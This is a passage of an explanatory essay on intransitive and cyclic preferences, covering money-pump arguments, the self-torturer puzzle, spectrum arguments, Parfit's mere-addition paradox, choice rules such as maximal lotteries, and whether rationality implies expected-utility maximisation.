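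The regretful woman has an answer that the man lacks. If she will feel worse about getting $1 when she could have had $3, then in that state she gets a bad feeling along with the $1, and her 10 cents buys relief from it. But if we include the feeling in the outcome, "a, having refused b" and "a, having refused c" are different gambles, and her preferences are no more cyclic than Maurice's. If she expects no such feeling, it is unclear why she squares the differences.

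In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended regret theory to choices among more than two actions. They showed that an agent who follows the theory would not trade in an endless circle or lose all her money to a money pump. But this doesn't answer Gustafsson's argument, which requires only that she lose a dollar.

### Steps too small to notice

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, gave a more sympathetic example of cyclic preferences. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) discusses a version in which Alice wears a machine that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. She can try out the settings for as long as she likes before starting at 0. Each week after that, she may turn the dial up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can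 never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, so she always prefers the higher one and the money. At 1,000, though, she would be in such pain that she would give back all $10 million to return to 0.

Quinn thought it natural for Alice to have these preferences. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that her situation, as he described it, is impossible. Suppose she visits each notch many times and writes down whether she feels no discomfort, slight discomfort, great pain and so on. Her answers may vary, so she records how often she gave each answer at each notch. If every notch had the same record as the next, notch 1,000 would have the same record as notch 0, and she would feel no pain at the top. Some turn of the dial must therefore change how she feels, or at least how likely she is to feel pain.

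This can be true even if Alice's powers of discrimination are limited. If we raise the voltage in tiny steps, even a meter that shows only whole kilovolts will change from 0 to 1 at one of them. Alice also may not always be able to pick out the harmful step by comparing two notches. If she goes back and forth between 750 and 751, her sense of one may blur into her sense of the other, even though the two feel slightly different when she comes to each from 0.

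In Erik Carlson's revised version of the puzzle, some steps do hurt. Going from notch 10 to notch 11, for example, might raise the chance that Alice feels slight discomfort at a given moment from 18% to 19%. The extra percentage point seems worth accepting for $10,000, and she reasons the same way at every notch.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think she is using a shortcut that psychologists have observed in real people. If two options are close in one respect and far apart in another, we ignore the first respect and decide by the second. They illustrate it with three job applicants:

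| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

An employer compares candidates on intelligence and experience. He treats a one-point difference in either as negligible, and goes by intelligence when neither difference is negligible. He prefers x to y and y to z for their experience, because the differences in intelligence are negligible. But those two differences add up to one that is not negligible, so he prefers z to x for intelligence.

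Voorhoeve and Binmore don't consider the shortcut foolish, since it saves effort, but they think rational people would revise their preferences once they saw where it led. Alice would give up more than $10 million to escape the pain of all thousand steps, an average of more than $10,000 a step. If the total harm is the sum of the harms of the steps, at least one step was a bad bargain. Someone defending her cycle can deny that the harms add up this way, but that is harder to do while claiming that each step is harmless, because the reason for ignoring each harm was its small size, and the combined harm isn't small.

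The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has used Alice's predicament to model procrastination, in which each further indulgence looks better than getting on with one's goals. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) replies that it isn't irrational to have such preferences or to choose by them. On that view, regret at the end doesn't prove that any of the choices was a mistake.

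### A long series of trade-offs

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed a more ambitious kind of case, now known as a spectrum argument. Its conclusion is about value rather than anyone's preferences, since they argue that outcomes themselves may fail to stand in a transitive order of better and worse. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* sets out three claims behind the argument:

1. Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
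2. Unpleasant experiences range in distinguishable steps from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

Binmore and Voorhoeve objected that these claims don't entail that transitivity fails, and compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise because he always has some distance left to cover. Suppose we reduce a pain of intensity 100 by 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. However many steps we take, the pain never falls below 80, so we never get to mild discomfort.

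We can close this gap by specifying a finite series. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, uses an example of Rachels's with 26 outcomes. The first is a year of excruciating agony, and each later outcome lasts twice as long as the one before, with slightly weaker pain. The last is 2²⁵ years, or about 34 million, of something like a hangnail. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first.

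Each step in the series seems to be an improvement when the order is reversed. Someone with the hangnail could halve his remaining time in pain by accepting slightly stronger pain, and could repeat this until he faced a year of agony. Unlike Alice, he can feel the difference at every step, so Voorhoeve and Binmore's first reply doesn't apply to him. Their second may, because he too lets a large difference in something else outweigh a small difference in intensity, and the small differences add up.

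Temkin's explanation is that different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration decides which of two similarly intense pains is worse, but no duration makes a hangnail as bad as agony. He concludes that value is "essentially comparative", meaning that how good an outcome is by itself may not settle how it compares with others. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that this gives very little support to intransitivity. If value is essentially comparative, we lose one reason to expect a single ranking, but comparisons can depend on both outcomes without forming a cycle.

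### Adding people to a population

Derek Parfit's mere-addition paradox raises the same difficulty about populations. Measure how well a life goes on a scale where anything above zero is worth living, and compare three populations:

| Population | Who lives in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | 100 people at 101, and 9,900 at 1 | 20,000 | 2 |
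| Large | 10,000 people at 3 | 30,000 | 3 |

Mixed seems better than Small, because everyone in Small gains a little and the additional people have lives worth living. Large seems better than Mixed, because it has as many people, a higher average and no inequality. But to many people Small seems better than Large, where everyone's life is barely worth living. If all three judgements are correct, "better than" is cyclic, and so are the preferences of anyone who follows these judgements.

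In Parfit's case, the original people gain nothing from the addition. Nebel notes that some would then call Small and Mixed incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. On this view, Small is better than Large and Large is better than Mixed, but Mixed isn't better than Small, so there is no cycle. The coffee drinker who couldn't weigh taste against sugar had the same pattern of preferences.

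Each judgement has opponents. Some philosophers accept that Large is better than Small, a result Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Others deny that adding people whose lives are barely worth living is an improvement. Temkin's diagnosis lets us keep all three judgements. The inequality in Mixed may count against it when we compare it with Large, but not when we compare it with Small, since the inequality arose only because more people came to exist, and nobody lost by it. This is a better reason for changing the weights than Thoma could give for her apartments, because how an inequality came about seems relevant to whether it is bad. But if we accept the diagnosis, we can no longer ask how bad the inequality in Mixed is without first asking what else might have happened.

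### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive because of what it means, much as Davidson held of "prefers". Comparatives in general seem to work this way, and we don't need to measure anyone to know that "taller than" is transitive. Benbaji (2009), in *Parity, Intransitivity, and a Context-Sensitive Degree Analysis of Gradablity*, describes Temkin as challenging what seems to be an analytic truth, a statement true because of what its words mean. Temkin grants that the words have a transitive sense. But he says that another relation matters for what we should do, that of having most reason to prefer one outcome to another, and that this relation need not be transitive. If he is right, facts about English comparatives can't settle the dispute.

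Michael Huemer's argument from combination opposes cyclic betterness without relying on the meaning of the word "better". Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Imagine three planets so far apart that nothing on one affects the others. In one possible history, the first planet has A, the second has B and the third has C. In another, they have B, C and A respectively. The first history is better on every planet, so it should be better overall. But both histories contain the same outcomes, so neither can be better unless it matters which planet an outcome is on.

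This argument has the same structure as the row-by-row comparison of Mr. S.'s tickets, and a defender of cycles can reply in the same way, by denying that judgments about each pair settle which whole is better. That reply is harder to defend here, because Mr. S. would get only one row of his ticket, whereas all three planets exist. It is hard to see what could make up for the second history being worse on every planet.

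Nebel's own argument combines pleasure and pain in one series:

| Outcome | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2²⁵ years, mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | 3 × 2²⁴ years, slightly stronger | 2 years, slightly weaker |
| … | … | … |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | 2²⁵ years, mild |

At each step the pleasure lasts half as long and the pain twice as long, with only slight changes in their intensity. The spectrum arguments imply that each outcome is worse than the one before. But they also imply that Z is better than A, because Z's ecstasy matters more than any amount of A's mild pleasure, and A's agony matters more than any amount of Z's mild pain. For the same reasons, A seems bad overall and Z seems good.

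Nebel then adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is itself bad. A is bad and B is worse, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad too, and so on until Z is bad, though it was supposed to be good. The argument never assumes transitivity. Someone who accepts the spectrum judgements must either reject the principle or say that none of these outcomes is good or bad, and Nebel thinks the second option would lead to saying that nothing is good or bad.

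Temkin seems to reject principles of this form. If you add many hairs to an evenly covered head but make the coverage slightly less even, the head seems hairier. After enough of these changes, the head has a six-inch bald spot and Temkin would call it bald, although each change seemed to make it hairier. Nebel doubts that the standards for "hairy" and "hairier" can differ so much. For value, he adds an argument from desire. If the principle about badness fails, then presumably so does its counterpart, that anything better than something good is good. We could then have reason to want one outcome and to prefer a second to it, but no reason to want the second. Nebel doubts that anyone could even have that combination of attitudes.

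He also considers making value relative to a point of view, so that we judge each step from a different place in the series. This would remove the conflict if we had no common standpoint. But we can imagine deciding whether to create someone who would live one of these 26 lives, and from that standpoint each life still seems worse than the one before.

### Where the series might break

If we reject the cycle, we have to reject at least one of the comparisons that produce it, and it is hard to say which. One proposal is that some neighbouring outcomes are incommensurate. In Ruth Chang's version, two things can be on a par, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. At some step in the chain from agony to hangnail, the later outcome would then not be worse, so there would be no cycle.

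Nebel thinks his combined series causes trouble for this proposal. If something is bad and a comparable thing is not, surely the bad one is worse. Suppose A is bad, and B is either worse than A or on a par with it. B can't be neutral or good, because it would then be better than A. So B is bad, and repeating this reasoning along the series again leads to the conclusion that Z is bad.

He tentatively prefers to blame vagueness. In the sorites paradox, someone with one dollar isn't rich, and one more dollar never makes a person rich, so billionaires aren't rich. We know that the argument fails, even if we can't say at which dollar. "Bad" is vague too, and it depends on several things at once. When one of them changes slightly and another changes a great deal, it seems that the slight change can't be what matters, but enough slight changes can add up to a decisive one.

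On one theory of vagueness, the series has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. On others, it is false that every step makes things worse, but no particular step definitely fails to. Both views are uncomfortable, but we already have to accept something similar about dollars and wealth. Accepting a cycle would add another oddity without solving the billionaire case. Nebel remains open to a third possibility, though he finds it hard to accept, that a long enough period of mild discomfort really is worse than a year of agony. In that case, the last link is false and there is no cycle.

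### Better and preferred

Even if "better than" is transitive by definition, that doesn't settle what people may prefer. Nebel himself finds it easy to see how someone could have intransitive preferences. The coffee drinker might think one cup is better than another only in the sense that she likes it more. Transitive betterness supports transitive preferences only if we add the premise that people should prefer what is better, and that premise helps only where one option is better than the other. May's students could reasonably disagree about whom to marry without any of them being wrong about value.

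Someone who does believe in an order of value independent of her preferences has more guidance on how to repair a cycle. *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers an agent who accepts transitivity and finds that his preferences violate it. It is reasonable to ask that his beliefs about which options are better guide the repair. If he tossed a coin to decide which preference to drop, he might restore transitivity by giving up the one he had most reason to keep.

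The inference also fails in the other direction. If Temkin is right, someone who always prefers the better outcome will sometimes have cyclic preferences, and the Upfront Money Pump will work on her if the premise about prices holds. Gustafsson's argument would then imply that it can be irrational for her to prefer what is better. One could accept that, or treat it as a reason to doubt a premise of the money pump. Cyclic betterness also doesn't settle what she should choose when she can have any outcome in the series. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* points out that several answers to which outcome in a spectrum is best overall are available whether or not betterness is transitive.

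## What can an agent with a cycle choose when every option is available?

Suppose the department head puts all three contracts on his desk and lets Mr. S. take whichever he likes. Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but each of these preferences is between two jobs, and he now has to choose from three. The most natural rule, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, permits an option if and only if the agent prefers no other option on the menu to it. Since Mr. S. prefers another job to each of the three, the rule permits none of them, which was Davidson and colleagues' original complaint about him.

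Mr. S. can still pick up a contract. The only problem is that his preferences seem to give him no reason to pick one over another. Several other rules give an answer, but each has a drawback.

### Which preferences always leave something to choose

The Maximization Rule permits at least one option from every finite menu if and only if the agent's preferences are acyclic. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) calls this a well-known and easily proved fact. If the agent has a cycle, the options in the cycle form a menu from which the rule permits nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule permits nothing from some finite menu. Then for every option on the menu, there is another that the agent prefers, so we can start anywhere and keep moving to a preferred option. Because the menu is finite, we must eventually return to an option we have already visited, which completes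 a cycle.

Acyclic preferences are therefore enough for choosing from a finite menu, even if they aren't transitive. The coffee drinkers whose preferences were intransitive but acyclic can all follow the rule. The one who couldn't weigh taste against sugar (A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A) should take A, since she prefers nothing to it. The one who cared only about taste (C ≻ A ∼ B ∼ C) may take B or C. With an infinite menu, even transitive preferences may not be enough. The colleague with the endless series of $1 offers had transitive preferences, but none of her possible results was the best.

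### Why Mr. S. must reverse any choice he makes

Sen studied two conditions on how an agent's choices from different menus should relate. Contraction requires that if she would choose an option from a menu, she would still choose it after other options are removed. Expansion requires that if she would choose an option from each of two menus, she would also choose it from the two combined. Sen proved in 1971 that an agent's choices from finite menus satisfy both conditions exactly when they follow the Maximization Rule for some underlying preferences (recounted in Brandl and Brandt 2017, *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*).

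Mr. S. cannot satisfy contraction if he chooses from pairs in line with his preferences. There are only three cases to check:

| He takes, from all three | The department head withdraws | He takes, from the remaining two |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | C | A |
| C | A | B |

In every row, the department head withdraws a job that Mr. S. likes less than the one he chose, yet the withdrawal makes him change his mind. Declaring all three jobs acceptable doesn't solve the problem, because contraction would then require A to be acceptable when only A and C are left, but he would take only C.

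Mr. S. loses nothing just by changing his mind, but it gives power to whoever writes the list of jobs. Each step down in rank, from A to B to C, adds $500 to the salary. If Mr. S. would take A from the full list, the department head can save $1,000 by adding B to a list of only A and C. If he would take B from the full list, the department head can save $500 by withdrawing C. If he would take C, the department head can save $500 by withdrawing A. Someone with complete and transitive preferences wouldn't be vulnerable to this, because withdrawing a job he was going to turn down would make no difference to him.

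Some reversals are harmless because the menu gives the agent new information. If Mr. S. inferred from an associate professorship on the list that the department was short of senior staff, he might expect more committee work as a full professor and think less of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mentions the reply that conditions like contraction apply only when a change of menu gives the agent no information about the options, but doubts that anyone can separate the two sorts of case without relying on criteria of the same type. Mr. S.'s reversal can't be justified this way, since he already knows everything that matters to him about the jobs.

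### Two rules that still give an answer

Gustafsson discusses two rules for agents with cycles. The rules differ when the menu also includes A−, the full professorship minus $1. As before, Mr. S. prefers A to A−, A− to B, and C to A−. Choosing A− when A is available would lose him a dollar for nothing, so a good rule should exclude A−.

Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything she likes less than B. The Uncovered-Choice Rule permits her to choose any option that nothing on the menu covers.

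| Option | He prefers it to | He likes it less than | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | No: he doesn't prefer C to B |
| A− | B | A, C | Yes, by A |
| B | C | A, A− | No: he prefers neither A nor A− to C |
| C | A, A− | B | No: he doesn't prefer B to A |

The rule therefore permits A, B and C and excludes A−.

Thomas Schwartz's Generalized Optimal-Choice Rule uses closed groups of options. A group is closed if the agent prefers nothing outside it to anything inside it. The rule permits every option that belongs to a closed group with no smaller closed group inside it. A closed group that contains A must also contain C, because Mr. S. prefers C to A. It must then contain B, because he prefers B to C, and A−, because he prefers A− to B. Starting from any of the other three options also brings in all four, so the only closed group is the whole menu, and the rule permits A−. Mr.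 S. could therefore follow the rule and pay a dollar for nothing in a single choice, without an exploiter or a series of trades.

Despite this apparent advantage of the Uncovered-Choice Rule, Schwartz's rule does better when there is no cycle. If the agent prefers nothing to an option, that option is a closed group by itself. With acyclic preferences, such options are the only smallest closed groups, so Schwartz's rule agrees exactly with the Maximization Rule. The Uncovered-Choice Rule sometimes departs from the Maximization Rule even then. For example, the drinker with A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A prefers A to B but not to C, so A doesn't cover B, and the Uncovered-Choice Rule lets her take B. It is hard to see why she should be allowed to, when A is available and she prefers nothing to it.

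Both rules permit all three original jobs, so neither helps Mr. S. choose among them. The Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes A− only while A is available, so it doesn't stop him from abandoning his plan and paying at the last offer of the standard money pump.

### Utilities for pairs

Both rules depend only on which of two options the agent prefers. Another approach also uses the strength of each preference and lets the agent choose by lottery. The mathematician Germain Kreweras described lotteries of this type in the 1960s, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of preference around them in the 1980s.

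Expected utility theory gives each gamble a number. Fishburn's theory gives a number, φ(p, q), to each pair of gambles. The number is positive if the agent prefers p to q, negative if she prefers q to p, and zero if she has no preference. The theory is called skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, after the two properties of φ:

- Skew-symmetry: φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), so she prefers p to q exactly as strongly as she disprefers q to p.
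- Bilinearity: φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · φ(a, b), where the sum runs over every pair of outcomes a and b, and p(a) and q(b) are their probabilities. In words, we imagine drawing one outcome from each gamble and average φ over the possible results.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(a, b) = u(a) − u(b). The sum then reduces to the expected utility of p minus that of q, which is positive exactly when p has the higher expected utility. The numbers around any loop add up to zero, as they did for the bettor, so they can't all be positive. If φ doesn't have this form, they can be, and we will suppose that they are for Mr. S.

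- φ(A, B) = 0.2
- φ(B, C) = 0.4
- φ(C, A) = 0.6

We could test these numbers by offering him a choice between B and a lottery with a two-in-three chance of A and otherwise C. The lottery's margin over B is ⅔ × 0.2 − ⅓ × 0.4 = 0, so he should be indifferent. If he is, his preference for B over C is twice as strong as his preference for A over B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities with gambles in much the same way. Both the unit and the zero of their scale are arbitrary, but here only the unit is, because zero stands for indifference.

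Brandl and Brandt prove that an agent's preferences fit some φ if and only if they satisfy three axioms. Continuity requires that strict preferences survive very small changes in probability. Convexity requires, among other things, that an agent who prefers each of two gambles to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to the third. Symmetry restricts how the agent's indifferences between mixtures relate to one another, and even Fishburn was unsure whether it was a testable hypothesis or more of a convention. Adding transitivity and independence to these axioms gives expected utility theory.

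### A lottery that he prefers nothing to

Suppose Mr. S. may now choose any lottery over the three jobs. At least one of these lotteries must pass the Maximization Rule. To see why, imagine a game in which two players each secretly name a job. If the first names a and the second names b, the second pays the first φ(a, b) dollars. If φ(a, b) is negative, the first pays the second that amount instead. Either player may use a lottery to decide which job to name.

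What one player wins, the other loses, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. With a suitable lottery, the first player can guarantee a certain amount on average, whatever the second does, and the second can prevent the first from averaging more. By skew-symmetry, that amount has to be zero. If the first player could guarantee more than zero, the second could copy the same lottery, and two players with the same lottery break even on average. By the same reasoning, the second player can't hold the first below zero. So some lottery does at least as well on average against every job, and therefore against every other lottery. This is a maximal lottery, and Mr. S. prefers nothing to it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training language models that also works directly with pairwise preferences.

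To find the maximal lottery, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three jobs. The lottery's margin over A is −0.2b + 0.6c, because Mr. S. likes B less than A by 0.2 and C more than A by 0.6. Its margin over B is 0.2a − 0.4c. If both are zero, then b = 3c and a = 2c, and since the three must add up to 1, we get a = ⅓, b = ½ and c = ⅙. Here is the check:

| Lottery against | Margin |
|---|---|
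| A | −½ × 0.2 + ⅙ × 0.6 = −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 |
| B | ⅓ × 0.2 − ⅙ × 0.4 = 0.067 − 0.067 = 0 |
| C | −⅓ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |

The lottery ties with each job. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is the margin between the other two, divided by the sum of all three margins. For A this is 0.4/1.2 = ⅓. C gets the smallest probability even though it has the largest margin, 0.6 over A, because with a margin that large, a small chance of C is enough to offset B's loss to A.

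The tie doesn't depend on these particular numbers. It follows from a fact of algebra that *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) uses. A table of the margins between an odd number of options is skew-symmetric, so its determinant is zero, which means that some weights, not all zero, balance every option at once. In a strict cycle of three, these weights can all be positive, and we can scale them to be probabilities.

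Maximal lotteries also exclude A−. If the missing dollar makes A− worse than A by 0.01 in every comparison, the lottery that ties with A beats A− by 0.01. Such lotteries exist in more complicated cases than Mr. S.'s, too. According to *Multicriteria Efficiency with Arbitrary Finite Sets and Cyclic Preferences* (1988), someone who compares finitely many options on several criteria can always find a lottery that no other lottery dominates, even if her preferences on each criterion are cyclic.

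Lotteries also remove the conflict with contraction, because Brandl and Brandt consider only menus that include every mixture of the options on them. Withdrawing B therefore also withdraws every lottery with a chance of B, including the one Mr. S. chose. He then takes C, but he hasn't turned down anything he previously chose. The department head can still influence Mr. S. by changing the list. By adding B to a list of A and C, he can replace a certain $6,000 salary with a lottery whose average salary is about $5,417. But adding or withdrawing a job that has no chance of being drawn no longer affects the choice.

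### Majorities and pairwise comparisons

A group with a majority cycle can use the same method. Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals, A, B, C and D. The delegates prefer A to B by a majority of 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. A and C each beat D by 80, and D beats B by 10. Dividing the first three margins as before gives the maximal lottery, in which A and B each have a chance of 1/6 and C has a chance of 2/3. This lottery does much better than D. For the three colleagues who disagreed about sugar, all the margins are equal, so each cup gets a chance of 1/3.

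Brandl and Brandt's main result concerns Arrow's theorem. Kenneth Arrow showed that a method for combining individual rankings must make one person a dictator if it turns any set of rankings into a transitive collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options only by how individuals compare those two. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and let the group choose lotteries over the options. They assume that preferences fit some φ, that there are at least five options, and that individuals may have a wide enough range of preferences. They prove that a method which treats everyone equally can satisfy Arrow's other two conditions only if individuals compare lotteries by pairwise comparison, meaning that someone prefers p to q when a draw from p is more likely to give her the better outcome than a draw from q. The only method that works for such people adds up their values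 of φ, and for any two of the original options the sum is the majority margin.

This is an elegant way around Arrow's theorem, but pairwise comparison is the likelier-winner rule again. As with the dice, it can give a person with a perfectly transitive ranking of outcomes, here a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, cyclic preferences between lotteries:

- p gives c for certain.
- q gives a with probability 2/5, and otherwise d.
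- r gives b with probability 3/5, and otherwise d.

She prefers p to q because c beats d with probability 3/5 and loses to a with probability 2/5. She prefers q to r because q does better whenever it gives a, which has probability 10/25, while r does better only when it gives b and q gives d, which has probability 9/25. But she prefers r to p because b beats c with probability 3/5. If she can choose only from these three lotteries and their mixtures, the margins of these preferences are 1/5, 1/25 and 1/5, so her maximal lottery gives p a 1/11 chance and q and r a 5/11 chance each. This leaves her with a 5/11 chance of ending up with d, which is a strange recommendation if d is a disaster and she could have had c for certain. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their result does not account for the intensity of individual preferences.

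### What happens after the draw

Brandl and Brandt also suggest that maximal lotteries answer the money-pump argument. They object that the pump splits the choice into three pairs. Someone who could choose from all three options and all their mixtures would pick the mixture he likes best and would not trade it for any later offer.

But Mr. S. doesn't like the mixture best in the ordinary sense, because although he prefers nothing to it, he doesn't prefer it to any of the jobs either. If the department head adds a penny to A, Mr. S. will swap his lottery ticket for it. If he takes each offer as it comes, he will then pay $1 to swap A for C and accept another penny to swap C for the ticket. He ends up with the ticket he started with and 98 cents less. Foresight would save him from this, because he wouldn't pay for C if he knew he would later exchange it for the ticket.

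The draw itself causes more trouble. Suppose the department head lets him draw and then offers one swap for $1. Whichever job Mr. S. gets, he prefers another by more than a dollar's worth:

| He draws | Chance | He pays $1 to swap it for |
|---|---|---|
| A | ⅓ | C |
| B | ½ | A |
| C | ⅙ | B |

The draw and the swap together give him A with probability ½, B with probability ⅙ and C with probability ⅓, minus $1 in every case. Since the original lottery tied with every job, it also ties with this new mixture before the fee, and the fee makes the mixture worse. So Mr. S. would rather draw and keep the result than draw and swap, yet he will swap whatever he draws.

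As in Gustafsson's scheme with the tickets and the die, Mr. S. loses money even with foresight. If the department head first offers to refrain from proposing any swap if Mr. S. pays 50 cents, he pays, because he prefers the original lottery minus 50 cents to the new mixture minus $1. Unlike in Gustafsson's scheme, he pays to keep a lottery even though there is nothing he prefers to it.

The department head would make things worse if, after the draw, he offered Mr. S. all the mixtures instead of one job, though that might seem fairer. If Mr. S. has drawn B and all the mixtures are still available, the Maximization Rule forbids him to keep B, since he prefers A. It allows only the lottery, so he has to enter it again. He will do the same after the next draw, and will never settle on a job unless someone withdraws the other options or he treats a draw as final.

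Fishburn (1991), in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, objected instead that money pumps apply transitive thinking, in the form of money, to a world of intransitive preferences, and Brandl and Brandt repeat this objection. It has some force, since an agent whose attitude to money was also cyclic might not see a smaller balance as a loss. But all the 50-cent scheme assumes about money is that Mr. S. prefers a lottery to the same lottery minus 50 cents, which few defenders of cyclic preferences would want to deny. LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, explored what such preferences imply for one-stage and two-stage decisions. They argued that a normative theory shouldn't exclude cycles, because people have good reasons for them in too many settings. One can accept that and still think that Mr. S. gets into difficulty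 at the second stage.

The difficulty disappears if the mixture can be put into effect without a draw. The delegates can divide the budget among the proposals, spending 25% on education, about 27% on transport, 30% on health and about 18% on the military. They then avoid a draw that would leave them with A, B or C when a majority would prefer something else. Mr. S. can't divide his choice in this way, because he can hold only one post. Even for the delegates, the method doesn't account for diminishing returns, though the first billion spent on health may do more good than the tenth.

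If he can commit himself to accepting the draw, however, he can let the lottery decide whether to aim for A, B or C, and he prefers no other plan to that one. In the Upfront Money Pump, for every plan that avoided the fee, there was another he preferred. By Rabinowicz's test his cycle is then benign, provided that a random choice can be reasonable. But he still has to carry out the plan, and Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice apply to it as much as to any other.

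## If cycles are irrational, does it follow that a capable agent maximises expected utility?

If the Upfront Money Pump succeeds, nobody can rationally have preferences like those of Mr. S, but this rules out only one of the four kinds of intransitive triple. An expected-utility agent must also avoid the other three, have complete preferences, and satisfy independence and continuity. Each of these requirements needs its own argument. Predicting that advanced AI will maximise expected utility requires a further argument, because a capable machine might not be ideally rational.

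### Indifference and small charges

One of the coffee drinkers has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. Suppose she holds A, the cup with one lump, and a waiter offers her A− (the same cup for a cent), then B, then C, stopping when she accepts an offer. The money pump worked on Mr. S. because he was sure to accept C, the last offer. She is indifferent between C and A, so she may refuse C and keep A. If she expects to do that, she will also refuse A− and B, and pay nothing.

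Gustafsson repairs the argument by adding a small charge. The drinker prefers A to B, so she should still prefer A to B if A comes with a one-cent charge (A−). She is indifferent between C and A, and any charge should break an indifference, so she prefers C to A−. Her preferences now form a strict cycle, B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B, which the waiter can exploit with the money pump.

We need two charges for the drinker who cares only about taste. Suppose she can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, and would pay up to ten cents for the sweeter cup.

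- She prefers one lump for free to two lumps for a cent, because they taste the same to her.
- She prefers two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents, for the same reason.
- She prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, because she can taste that difference.

The assumption that any charge breaks an indifference is a special case of transitivity, so the repair partly assumes what it is meant to show. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar, even though she would prefer the free Boston trip to the one-dollar trip. Gustafsson replies that indifference that persists despite a charge has the same problem as a preferential gap, so a money pump for gaps would work against it too. The repair then depends on whether there is a good money pump for gaps.

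### Three tickets for the same cups

In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a second repair, which doesn't assume that charges break indifference. The drinker chooses one of three tickets, and a die roll determines which cup she gets.

| The die shows | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 or 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 or 6 | C | A | B |

The drinker with A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A prefers the cup from ticket 1 to the cup from ticket 2 in the first two rows, and is indifferent in the third. So it seems she should prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. By the same reasoning, she should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3, and ticket 3 to ticket 1. The drinker who cares only about taste has a strict preference in only one row of each comparison, but that is enough to give her a strict cycle too.

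This uses a slightly stronger form of the row-by-row principle that raised a problem for Mr. S. without any trades. The stronger form also covers cases in which one ticket is better in some row that might come up and at least as good in the rest. Anyone who defends cycles by rejecting the weaker form must also reject the stronger one.

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) accepts the principle but sees two problems in applying it. The first is that the exploiter can't decide what the drinker believes about the die. If the drinker who cares only about taste is certain that it won't show 1 or 2, she has no reason to prefer ticket 3 to ticket 1, and the strict cycle disappears. Mongin calls what remains a well-behaved ordering, but that seems too generous. If she ignores the row she considers impossible, she prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2 and ticket 2 to ticket 3 but is indifferent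 between ticket 3 and ticket 1, which is still intransitive. Besides, Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which she trusts the die.

The second problem is that a person's preferences may depend on the event that decides the bet. Mongin imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. He will find Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m) equally dull if he is in excellent shape, and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre shape. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair shape, and even then he will be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others. If his fitness decides which mountain he gets, he has a strict preference at no more than one level of fitness, so no cycle can form. Mongin adds that a roulette wheel wouldn't help, because the result of the spin would leave the climber's fitness, and therefore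 his preferences, undecided.

But we can apply the principle to all nine combinations of a colour and a level of fitness. We replace the cups in the table with mountains and the rolls of the die with colours. For any two tickets, the climber is indifferent in eight combinations. In the ninth, he is in fair shape, and one ticket gives him Mont Blanc and the other Gran Paradiso. He should therefore prefer one ticket in each pair, and these preferences form a cycle. Mongin's objection still applies to people whose preferences also depend on the wheel, such as a man who is superstitious about colours. Mongin concludes that this limits the repair's scope but does not invalidate it.

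Neither repair works against the drinker who can't weigh taste against sugar. She prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare C with A (A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A). She may still be unable to compare them after a small charge, and the row-by-row principle doesn't apply to a row in which she can't compare the cups. Without completeness, Gustafsson can show only that no chain of weak preferences containing a strict one leads back to its start. To get full transitivity, he has to show that rational people can compare any two options.

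### Torn between an egg and an album

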